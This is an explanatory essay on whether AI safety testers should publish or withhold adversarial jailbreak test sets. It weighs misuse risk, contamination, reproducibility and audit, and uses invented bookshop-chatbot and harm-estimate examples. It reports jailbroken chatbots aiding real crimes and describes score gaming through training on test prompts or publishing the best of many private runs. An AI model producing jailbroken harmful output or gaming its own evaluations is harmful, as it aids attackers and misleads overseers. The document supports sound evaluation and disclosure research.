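# Withholding adversarial test sets: security, disclosure and the independent checking of AI safety evaluations

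## What an adversarial test contains and which parts are withheld

Companies that build AI chatbots train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon, and often add filters that catch harmful answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI system to produce what these safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the red team (the people who simulate attacks) at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that works consistently.

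An adversarial test set is a collection of inputs designed to make an AI system's safeguards fail. Testers run it on the system to measure how often this happens. They may publish the result as a safety claim, a statement about how the system behaves under test, such as a low rate of successful attacks. They often withhold the inputs, perhaps for good reasons, but readers then have to rely mostly on the tester's word. How much readers can check for themselves depends on which parts of the test are withheld.

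### From a prompt to a percentage

In a hypothetical example, a bookshop's chatbot recommends detective novels, and its one rule is never to reveal the murderer. A tester writes 50 plain requests, each asking directly how one book ends. The chatbot refuses 49 times and reveals one ending, so it fails 2% of the time without any attack. The tester then rewrites each request in four ways intended to get round the rule and sends each of the resulting 200 adversarial prompts once.

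A judge then decides which of the 200 responses broke the rule. The judge may be a person but is increasingly another AI model that follows written grading instructions, called a rubric. The judge marks 18 responses as failures, so the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the judge counts as safeguard failures, is 18/200, or 9%. The bookshop then announces its safety claim, that its chatbot withstands 91% of attempts to extract an ending.

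The 91% depends on several choices. Suppose that 12 more responses named no murderer but narrowed the field to two suspects. Under a stricter rubric, these would count as failures and the ASR would be 15%. Or suppose that the 18 failures fell on 18 different books. A customer willing to try all four rewrites would then have learned the endings of 18 of the 50 books, or 36%. Results from real tests depend on similar choices. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that different automated judges encode different definitions of success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) got a mean ASR of 96.0% or 2.7% for one type of attack, depending on the judge. They also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing only the number and arrangement of attempts.

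*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-sized test of this kind. MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics that builds AI benchmarks, ran it on eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The team chose 264 plain requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and transformed them with twelve known jailbreak techniques. It left one technique out of the results because the automated judge could not handle it. The models gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the adversarial ones. Maple and colleagues call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the Resilience Gap. They report it because an attack success rate alone does not show whether the attack caused a model to respond unsafely or the model would have done so for the plain request anyway.

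### The parts of a test

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the general safety benchmark on which the MLCommons jailbreak test builds. It divides a benchmark into an assessment standard, prompts, an evaluator, grading and reporting, and the infrastructure that runs them. Deciding what to keep secret requires a finer division, because different pieces are useful to an attacker and to a checker. The last column below shows what MLCommons did with each piece of its jailbreak test.

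| Part | Use to an attacker | Use to a checker | MLCommons jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Slight; most people could write them | Show which harms the test covers | Chosen from a public pool of about 12,000 |
| Adversarial versions | Ready for immediate use | Show how strong the attacks were; necessary for a rerun | Withheld |
| Attack code | Produces new attacks for requests outside the test | Shows how the prompts came about | Withheld |
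| Model responses | Contain the harmful content wherever the attack worked | Allow regrading | Kept for authorised review |
| Grading rubric | Almost none | Shows what counts as a failure | Published |
| Judge | A practice target for refining attacks | Allows a measurement of grading errors | Stages and error rates published; models, instructions and thresholds kept for authorised review |
| Item-level results | Show which attack works on which system | Allow a recount; show whether a few attacks cause most failures | Kept for authorised review |
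| Totals | A rough guide to the weakest systems | State the claim, with nothing to check it against | Published for each system; by harm and attack type only as averages over all systems |

The rubric is the least risky part to publish. In the MLCommons version, the judge scores a response from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and from 0 to 2 on whether it gives practical help. In nine of the eleven harm categories, a response fails if it scores 2 on either scale; for privacy and sexual content, only the practical help scale applies. Anyone can apply these rules to responses they have collected without seeing the secret prompts. The adversarial prompts and the attack code are harder to publish safely, because the features that make them useful for rerunning the test also make them useful for an attack.

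A tester can partly disclose a test by publishing item-level results without the text of the prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) comes with the judge's verdict on every prompt but identifies each prompt only by a number and its source. The prompts all come from published collections, so a checker can look them up. The release leaves out the models' responses, so a checker who doubts a verdict would have to generate new ones, which is possible because the code and models are public. If the test set were secret and the model private, a checker could do little with the same list of verdicts beyond recounting them.

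Even the name of the tested system can be sensitive. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute's red team got one system to give step-by-step instructions for a lethal mixture. For safety reasons, the newspaper agreed not to name the system.

### Who withholds what

Many testers withhold nothing. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues catalogued 144 open datasets published up to December 2024 for testing or improving the safety of language models, including 13 jailbreak sets published since August 2023. For 69 of the 144, every author worked at a university or a nonprofit. Companies also release datasets. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* reports that one red-teaming dataset the company gave away has been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. Röttger and colleagues counted only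 datasets that anyone can download, so their figures don't show how many sets stay private.

Researchers and benchmark bodies withhold different parts of their adversarial tests. A peer review reproduced in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes MHJ, a set of 2,912 prompts from 537 jailbreak conversations. The public release includes the prompts but leaves out the models' answers and any material under export control. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* also leaves out the answers. MLCommons withholds the adversarial prompts themselves. A plausible explanation is that the researchers saw the danger mainly in the harmful content of the answers, while a benchmark body must also keep its prompts fit for testing the next system.

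Developers often disclose less. They report test results in a "system card", a document that accompanies a new model, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that there can be few details of how the company reached those results. Under full withholding, the public gets only a total or a verbal summary.

Governments also withhold test data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has set up a programme in which volunteers submit models for testing on unseen data in a closed environment (*AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map*, 2026). The programme tests general performance, not resistance to attacks, but the same arrangement would suit adversarial tests.

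Delay and restricted access are compromises between publishing a test in full and withholding it entirely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, combines both in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a scheme for reporting on tests of whether AI systems could help with biological weapons. The public would see the research question, general method, main findings and limitations, plus one sample benchmark question with hazardous details blacked out. Government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers would also see the detailed methods and analysis. Only those who need the information for a decision, such as the developer, would see specific vulnerabilities until the developer has fixed the problem or a set time, such as 12 months, has passed.

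Several of these rules depend on how the test turns out. An evaluator would normally name the models tested, but not if the results exposed a vulnerability that could significantly raise the risk of biological harm. This is sensible in each case, but it biases the public record because reassuring results appear in more detail than alarming ones. The Forum's brief reports a partial defence of this imbalance. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less likely to be hazardous. The argument is weaker for jailbreak tests. A prompt that fails against a well-protected system may still work against a weaker one, so a low ASR does not make the prompts safe to publish.

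### Reasons for secrecy

The best-known reason for withholding parts of a test is the risk of misuse. Maple and colleagues distinguish information that merely documents a weakness from information that substantially reduces the effort, skill or resources needed to exploit it. They treat every release as irreversible and judge it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a system that turns published jailbreak papers into runnable code, shows why this distinction is hard to draw. According to its impact statement, the code makes results comparable across papers but may also make misuse easier.

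Testers also keep prompts secret to prevent contamination, in which test material reaches a model's training or tuning and the score no longer reflects unseen cases. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators that private questions or answers reduce this risk. AILuminate accordingly keeps its official prompt set private and has a separate public practice set. Contamination matters even when the prompts are harmless, as the bookshop's 200 are. A developer who trained the chatbot on them could lower the 9% figure without making the chatbot any better at keeping other endings secret. MLCommons also keeps its judge's component models and instructions private, so that developers cannot tune a system to get favourable verdicts from it.

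Commercial and reputational interests are also reasons for withholding material. The Frontier Model Forum lists "proprietary" datasets alongside those too sensitive to release, although a dataset can easily be one without being the other. Drawing on his own experience of reporting jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that AI companies have an incentive to downplay outside researchers' findings, and that non-disclosure agreements can keep those findings from the public.

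A tester may cite one reason for withholding material while acting on another, so it helps to look at who is kept out. Concern about misuse is a reason to keep a jailbreak from the public, but the developer has to see it to fix it. Concern about contamination is a reason to keep prompts from the developer, who is best placed to train on them. MLCommons therefore favours telling developers in general terms how a system failed while protecting the test items. It limited this release to open-weight models partly because it could then control what happened to the prompts after use. Neither concern is a reason to refuse a vetted auditor who will keep the material confidential, so a company that does so has more to explain.

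The reasons for withholding also stop applying at different times. Publishing a jailbreak is much less dangerous once the developer has fixed it in a model it controls, but this doesn't hold for open-weight models, which nobody can patch centrally. Once a tester retires a test, it no longer matters whether developers have seen it, but a result can remain embarrassing indefinitely.

Some withholding fits none of these categories. MLCommons withheld each system's results for each kind of harm because it could not yet attach proper margins of error to them. It expects to release such figures once it can.

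### Reproduction, replication and audit

A safety claim can be checked in several ways, and keeping the prompts secret does not prevent all of them. Critics who say that nobody can check a claim may mean any of these.

Direct reproduction means rerunning the same test on the same material to see whether the reported result returns. For the bookshop, this means using the same 200 prompts, the same version of the chatbot with the same settings, and the same judge. The rate may still come back as 8% or 11%, since chatbots vary their answers, but a rerun would expose an invented figure or a gross miscount. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate a web browser, makes such a check possible by providing public code, attack templates and records of every run, exact model versions, and a single command that repeats each phase. The check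 works only while the companies keep those model versions available, and outsiders cannot do it if the prompts are secret.

Conceptual replication tests the same claim with newly made material, so it needs nothing secret. A sceptical customer could write 200 new prompts for the bookshop's chatbot and get an ASR of 22%. That result would be useful, but it would not show that the 9% was false, because the new prompts might be harder. The same problem affects comparisons between versions of the MLCommons benchmark. The Resilience Gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version and 7.57 in version 1.0, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as improved safety, since the models, requests, attacks and judge all differ.

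They also report that they sometimes could not match the success rates in the papers from which they took their attacks. They attribute this to different definitions of success, different grading methods, newer models, and attacks that transfer poorly between models. Because they changed the requests, the models and the judging, they were closer to replicating those studies than to reproducing them, so a mismatch casts doubt on the original figures but does not disprove them.

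In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a developer's safety claims with access to non-public material. An auditor could read the bookshop's 200 prompts, regrade the responses, recount the 18 failures and ask why the tester chose those four rewrites, all without running the chatbot again. MLCommons stores its attack prompts, model outputs, timestamps and scoring records for this purpose. Maple and colleagues mention only one review so far, in which a member organisation of the association, rather than an outside body, reviewed the attack implementations. An auditor with access to the system as well as the prompts can also rerun the test as a direct reproduction, although the public still has to trust the auditor's account of the result.

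## How publishing a jailbreak set could help attackers

All of these checks would be easier if testers simply published their prompts. The usual objection is that attackers would then use them. For that to cause serious harm, four things have to be true:

1. The prompts still work on systems that people can use.
2. The attackers could not have got an equally good jailbreak elsewhere.
3. They use the prompts before the developer fixes the weakness.
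4. The system's responses give them real help towards serious harm.

If any of these is false, publication adds little or no harm, however alarming the prompts look.

### Documented misuse

Criminals use jailbreaks. Hackers stole 195 million identities from nine Mexican government systems with help from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (2026). Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a lone Russian speaker who, from September 2025, used a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini for propaganda, password theft and a cryptocurrency fraud. He also used it to control eight computers at a dental clinic, according to Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak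 Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack plans.

A less certain account, Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, describes an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) that attacked a telecoms company and 13 organisations hosted on its infrastructure. According to its records, the agent had access to millions of patient files, but the researchers who found the records do not say whether they checked this with any victim.

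These cases show that attackers want jailbreaks, but not that they need researchers to supply them. The hackers in the Mexican case sent Claude more than 1,000 prompts to get past its refusals. The closest evidence on the effect of publishing a jailbreak comes from a criminal forum. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a forum user posted a tutorial on jailbreaking Claude on 31 March 2026, and that another user confirmed the methods. On 21 June, the first user advertised a hacking tool built on them. Because he had written the tutorial himself, the case doesn't show what his readers gained from it.

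### Whether the prompts still work

A jailbreak set records the weaknesses of particular versions of particular models. Companies replace their models often, so an old set may contain few prompts that work on current models. Even a universal jailbreak may fail on the next model, because "universal" means it works across requests, not across models.

The evidence on whether prompts transfer between models is mixed. When Maple and colleagues could not match the success rates in earlier papers, they partly blamed attacks that transfer poorly. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* also points to poor transfer. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry about jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, which they consider the most potent kind. They also cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, which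 suggests that a method can succeed against one company's defences and fail against another's. None of these sources provides a transfer rate that a tester could use to make a decision.

However, an attacker does not need a high success rate. In the bookshop example, 18 of the 200 adversarial prompts worked. If only a tenth of those 18 also worked on a rival shop's chatbot, someone would still find one or two by trying all 200, which takes little effort. An old set, or one that transfers poorly, is safe to publish only if almost none of its prompts still work. A tester can check this by running the set on current systems shortly before releasing it.

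### Whether attackers already have equivalents

Skilled testers almost always find a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the research that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite, combinations of simple, public techniques were enough. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) released a public collection of 445,752 jailbreak entries from 48 sources. Publishing another set would add little unless its prompts worked better than those already in the collection.

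People without the skill to find a jailbreak can buy one. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes how people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. Others sell access to a chatbot that already doesn't refuse requests. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports on a subscription service for criminals that resells jailbroken access to the chatbot Grok at publicly listed prices. Markovic's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes another such service that can write malware.

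Attackers can also choose a model with weak safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, Chinese hackers favour models from the Chinese company DeepSeek partly because the models' safeguards are weak. An analyst at TeamT5, the Taiwanese firm behind the research, says Western models are highly sought after, but their safeguards take much more effort to bypass.

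His remark suggests that equivalent jailbreaks are common for weakly protected systems and rarer for the best protected ones. *State of Jailbreaks* supports this, reporting that the time the AI Security Institute's experts needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Publishing a prompt that took 10 minutes to find saves an attacker very little, but one that took an expert 7 hours could give a beginner an attack he would never have found. The argument for withholding jailbreaks that still defeat safeguards therefore gets stronger as safeguards improve.

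### Whether the developer can fix the weakness first

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Google has said that such problems require long-term work across several disciplines. Both may be correct, since blocking a known prompt can be quick even if removing the underlying weakness is slow. That would explain why the AI Security Institute keeps finding new jailbreaks in systems whose makers fix the old ones.

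A fix also depends on someone at the company reading the tester's report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the company behind Grok, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave say the public cannot see how quickly companies respond to such findings, so a tester who wants to publish after the fix has to ask the developer or test the prompts again.

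Developers can also act against the people who misuse a model. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes banning ChatGPT accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups and were being used to try to develop malware. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the Mexican theft, although a ban cannot recover stolen records.

Neither remedy works for open-weight models. Each user has a copy that keeps running unchanged after the developer releases a safer version. The developer has no accounts to ban and usually can't tell how the copies are used. A jailbreak for such a model therefore works as long as people use that version. Publishing it helps attackers less, though, because they already have easier methods. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and someone who controls a copy can alter the model so that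 it stops refusing.

### Whether the responses give real help

An attack success rate is a poor measure of how useful the responses were. Under the MLCommons rubric, for example, a response that approves of a harmful act can fail even if it gives no practical help. A response can also be detailed but wrong, or repeat information available in any library.

Real attacks give mixed evidence on how much AI helps attackers. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes a hacker whose AI agent chose its own targets and attacked them, without success. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand, and three of those attacks succeeded. But the researchers who uncovered the operation estimated that the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. TeamT5 reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups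 have more than doubled their attacks since they began handing work to AI, but a count of attacks does not measure damage.

A jailbroken model is only part of what an attacker needs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) notes that anyone can download software that connects an AI model to hacking tools and automates each step of an attack. This makes a jailbroken model more useful to people who could not have built that software themselves. For other kinds of harm, such as making a weapon, software cannot supply the remaining steps because they happen in the physical world.

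### Speech, cyberattacks and weapons

The misuse argument is weak for offensive speech. Anyone can write an insult without an AI system, and one more insult usually does little damage. Volume can matter. The Russian speaker's propaganda channel had about 17,000 subscribers, but he had run it for years before he automated it.

The risk from cyberattacks is harder to judge. Many people want help with them, but many can already use DeepSeek or a paid service instead. The harm ranges from none, when a scan finds no flaw, to the theft of a country's tax records. Victims can also defend themselves, because an attack usually needs a flaw in their systems that they can repair. A jailbreak set aimed at cyberattacks is therefore most dangerous when it unlocks a model much more capable than the ones attackers can already use freely.

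Few people want to build a biological or chemical weapon, but those who do have fewer substitutes for a published jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the AI Security Institute's experts needed 5 hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The possible harm is also far greater than from other harmful content. It is less clear how much a chatbot's answer would contribute, since the reader would still need materials and practical skill. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say only that jailbroken models "may" already be able to help.

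Publishing the speech prompts while withholding the weapons prompts is safe only if each jailbreak is specific to its request. If a jailbreak is universal, a reader can take the wording that produced an insult and attach a request about a weapon. MLCommons applied the same techniques to every kind of harm, so its mildest adversarial prompts could reveal how the most dangerous ones work. Testers should judge a universal jailbreak by the worst request it unlocks, whatever request they used to demonstrate it.

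### The case for openness from computer security

Software security researchers have long argued over whether to publish vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated that an encryption system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Advocates of openness often appeal to this principle. By this standard, a chatbot whose safeguards fail once attackers learn certain prompts was never secure, and withholding those prompts mainly keeps customers from learning that it is insecure.

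Kerckhoffs's principle is about what designers should assume attackers know, and it does not require researchers to give attackers that information now. It also depends on a key, a small secret that the owner can replace if it leaks. A chatbot's safeguards have no such part, because the weakness lies in the trained model and its filters.

A more practical argument is that publicity makes companies act. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch for a flaw, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that had not gone through CERT/CC, a centre that passes reports to the companies affected. This may reflect the centre's good contacts with vendors, so publicity is perhaps not the only way to speed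 up patching.

Publicity also informs attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied this effect in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* using 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They recorded the traffic in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, searched it for attempts to exploit any of 328 vulnerabilities, and found attempts on only 44.

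The three researchers then compared the change in attacks on newly published flaws with the change in attacks on flaws that were still secret. They estimated that publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. A regression that allowed for lasting differences between the flaws also found an increase, but of only 0.11.

The team also found that secrecy often failed to keep attackers out. It recorded 153 cases of a flaw being attacked in a given period, and in 37 of them nobody had yet published the flaw. Patches also helped attackers by showing them where the flaw was. The first attack came on average 40 days after publication if there was no patch and 16 days after if there was one. Attacks could still work because many users were slow to install the patch. This danger is smaller for a chatbot on a company's own servers, because users have nothing to install and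 outsiders cannot inspect the change.

Later work by Mitra and Ransbotham (2012), *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks*, also found that, compared with limited disclosure, full disclosure made attacks spread faster and raised the risk of a first attack. The closest software equivalent of a jailbreak prompt is exploit code, a ready-made program for attacking a software flaw. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports on a study of the release of exploit code. In about nine of 15 months, attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them, and defenders were ahead in the other six.

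These results favour telling the vendor first, with a real prospect of publication later, over publishing everything on the first day. They do not support permanent secrecy, which would remove much of the vendor's reason to act quickly.

### Whether the lessons carry over to AI

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that AI researchers have relied too heavily on ideas from computer security. Their main example is the dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages from 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics responded with standard arguments for disclosing software flaws, saying that determined attackers would build their own version and that defenders needed the model to prepare.

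Shevlane and Dafoe accept that the arguments for publication often hold for software, but only because of how software flaws are found and fixed. Patches are often easy to write, they remove the flaw completely, and they are easy to distribute. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the same flaw unaided, so they learn less from publication. Misuse of AI, by contrast, often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Nobody can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice, and a system that detected fake voices might have to monitor ordinary calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They do not weigh the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and public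 scrutiny, so their conclusion is not a complete case for secrecy.

Their argument only partly applies to jailbreaks. They were mostly concerned with research that gives people a new ability, such as generating text or speech. A jailbreak is a flaw in a product, which the developer can often address. Fixing a chatbot on a company's servers is like changing a website, their example of a fix that takes effect immediately. A jailbreak of an open-weight model is more like another of their examples, a flaw in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. Building owners could fully remove that flaw only by replacing their lock systems.

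In other respects, jailbreaks are worse than software flaws. Blocking one jailbreak leaves a model vulnerable to others, whereas a patch usually fixes a software flaw. Once a program is patched, the old exploit no longer works on it, but someone who used a jailbreak to get instructions for a weapon still has them after the jailbreak is blocked.

Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who gain most from publication because they are skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. A ready-made prompt takes almost no skill to use, so publishing it extends this zone to beginners. A general description of the weakness helps only the smaller group who can turn it into a working attack. The developer needs only a private report to start on a fix. Publication adds pressure on the developer, warns other companies and gives evidence to outsiders who want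 to check the test, but releasing less than the full prompts may achieve much of this.

### A worked estimate

The four links can be turned into a rough calculation:

added harm = likely users × share who lacked an equivalent × share of use before a fix × harm per use

"Likely users" means people who would try the published prompts on a system where they still work, which covers the first link. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a tester wants to publish prompts that get a chatbot to write fraudulent messages. About 2,000 criminals would each use the prompts once, 10% of those criminals have no equivalent already, 25% of the use would come before the fix, and each use would do £400 of damage. The added harm is 2,000 × 0.10 × 0.25 × £400, or £20,000. If letting outsiders check the test is worth £50,000, the tester should publish.

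| Invented case | Likely users | Lacked an equivalent | Use before a fix | Harm per use | Added harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, hosted chatbot | 2,000 | 10% | 25% | £400 | £20,000 | Publish |
| Fraud, open-weight model | 2,000 | 10% | 100% | £400 | £80,000 | Withhold |
| Fraud, open-weight model with uncensored copies in circulation | 2,000 | 2% | 100% | £400 | £16,000 | Publish |
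| Weapons, hosted chatbot | 20 | 60% | 25% | £100,000 | £300,000 | Withhold |

In the second row, the developer can no longer fix the model, and that change alone means the tester should withhold the set. In the third, uncensored copies of the model are already circulating, so only 2% of users lack an equivalent and the tester should publish. A tester who considered only whether anyone could fix the model would wrongly withhold the set in this case.

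In the weapons case, harm per use determines the result. The number of users falls by a factor of 100, but harm per use rises from £400 to £100,000, which represents a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing £1 billion of damage. A faster fix would help only if it came before about 4% of the use had happened, because otherwise the added harm stays above £50,000. The two shares can't exceed 100%, which limits how far a mistake about them can understate the harm, but there is no such limit on harm per use.

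The formula is easy to misuse. Each share should describe the people left after the previous step. Those who lacked an equivalent may be less skilled than the rest and do less damage. A tester should not reduce the second factor just because another researcher will probably publish something similar soon. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that excuse because every researcher could use it, and ask instead what decision one would want the whole field to make. Publication also led software vendors to fix flaws faster, and the formula does not include any such benefit.

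In the weapons case, the chance of disaster matters most and is also the least certain number. If it were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the added harm would be £30,000 and the tester should publish. To determine which figure is right, specialists would have to read the responses and judge how far someone could get by following them, because an attack success rate does not measure this.

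## How exposure makes a test misleading

That estimate covers only misuse. Contamination can make a test misleading even when its prompts are harmless. Suppose the bookshop's developer obtains the 200 adversarial prompts, trains the chatbot to refuse every one and runs the test again. The ASR falls from 9% to zero. A tester then writes 200 new prompts of equal difficulty, and 12 of them (6%) still extract an ending. Of the nine-point drop, three points reflect better resistance and six come from contamination.

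The three points are worth having, since training on known attacks can make a model safer. MLCommons warns that training on AILuminate's prompts can teach a model to handle them well without improving its general safety "to the same degree". A contaminated score therefore doesn't prove that a system is unsafe, but readers can't tell how well a low ASR would carry over to new prompts.

### How prompts reach the developer

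A developer may train on a published test set deliberately, or by accident after collecting it with other data from the web. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, consider accidental contamination highly likely given how much training data companies now gather.

Even if test prompts are kept off the web, the test itself can expose them to the developer. To test a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers, a tester has to send the prompts there, and the developer can log them. MLCommons warns that logged prompts can easily end up in later training data unintentionally.

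Chatbot Arena gives an idea of the scale of exposure. Visitors to the website enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a company that connects its own model to the site can collect every prompt sent to that model. If another firm hosts the model, its developer often has to rely on public data or ask the site for 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's test prompts.

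Ghosh and colleagues list exposure during testing as one way AILuminate could fail. To guard against leaks, contracts also forbid the firms that write the prompts from licensing the same material to other customers. For version 1.0, MLCommons did not plant "canary" data, which would later reveal whether a model had trained on the prompts, or search the internet for leaked copies.

### What contamination does to a score

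Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect by deliberately training models on test data. They mixed web text with copies of MATH, a public test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, and varied the number of copies from zero to 3,162. For each number of copies, they trained a separate language model at each of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

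With up to 10 copies of the test in their training data, the models scored close to the uncontaminated baseline, which was almost zero. At about 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. When the team changed only the wording of the problems or only the numbers, scores fell back to the baseline. The models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics, although models this small could hardly have learned much.

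The MATH test contains about 1.4 million tokens (words or parts of words), so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training data. A few stray copies would be a far smaller share of a commercial model's training data, so deliberate tuning may be a bigger danger than accidental scraping. But even a single copy made almost all the models better at predicting the text of the solutions than the team estimated an uncontaminated model could become with unlimited computing power. Larger models also gained more from the same number of copies.

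This was a capability test, and contamination could have a stronger or weaker effect on a safety test. Each maths problem needs a different solution, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that long solutions were harder to recall. A refusal is short and can be much the same for every prompt, so it should be easier to learn. But the MATH copies included the solutions, and a published list of jailbreak prompts without answers doesn't teach a model to refuse them unless the developer adds refusals to the training data.

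Singh and colleagues provide evidence on tuning, though from a test of what users prefer. They trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. This kind of inflation doesn't require training data to match test questions word for word, so a tester who checks only for exact copies can miss it.

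### Publishing the best of many private runs

A developer can also get a misleading score without training on the test, by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues found 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena in the month before the company released Llama 4. To measure how much luck can add to a score, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the site, but the result for identical copies doesn't depend on their view of Meta.

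The same practice would make a chatbot look safer than it is. Suppose each of the bookshop's 200 prompts has a 9% chance of working, and the developer runs the test on 27 identical copies of the chatbot. The luckiest copy would fail about 10 times on average, for an ASR of 5%. With 12,000 prompts, the lowest ASR among the 27 runs would still be about 8.5%. A large test set therefore protects well against luck, as long as the differences people care about are also large.

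*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examines 394 cases in which a capability leaderboard placed one model directly above another. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if the developer had tested only one version. Another lead, held by the third-place model, was convincing on that assumption but would no longer be if the developer had privately tried three or more versions.

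Outsiders rarely know how many versions a developer tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many it could have tried before luck might explain a published lead. The number is higher when the versions are alike, because near-identical versions tend to fail on the same questions, so each extra one adds less chance of a lucky high score. In the scenarios they examined, 27 related versions needed the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. A developer could remove much of the guesswork by publishing the number of versions tested and all their scores.

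### AILuminate's practice, official and reserve prompts

The design of AILuminate, a safety test, addresses several of these problems. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, with 1,000 prompts in each set for each of 12 kinds of harm. Developers can work with one of them, the practice set, and MLCommons grades systems on the other, the official set.

| Set | Prompts | Who can obtain it | What a developer learns |
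|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, taken from the practice set | Anyone | The verdict on each prompt |
| Practice | 12,000 | Anyone whose request MLCommons approves | The verdict on each prompt |
| Official | 12,000 | Nobody outside MLCommons, except through logs | Grades, overall and for each kind of harm |

Because the two large sets came from one pool, a system should score about the same on both. A system that does much better on the practice set has probably learned that set. The licence forbids training on the practice prompts, and MLCommons can permanently ban a system whose developer breaks its rules.

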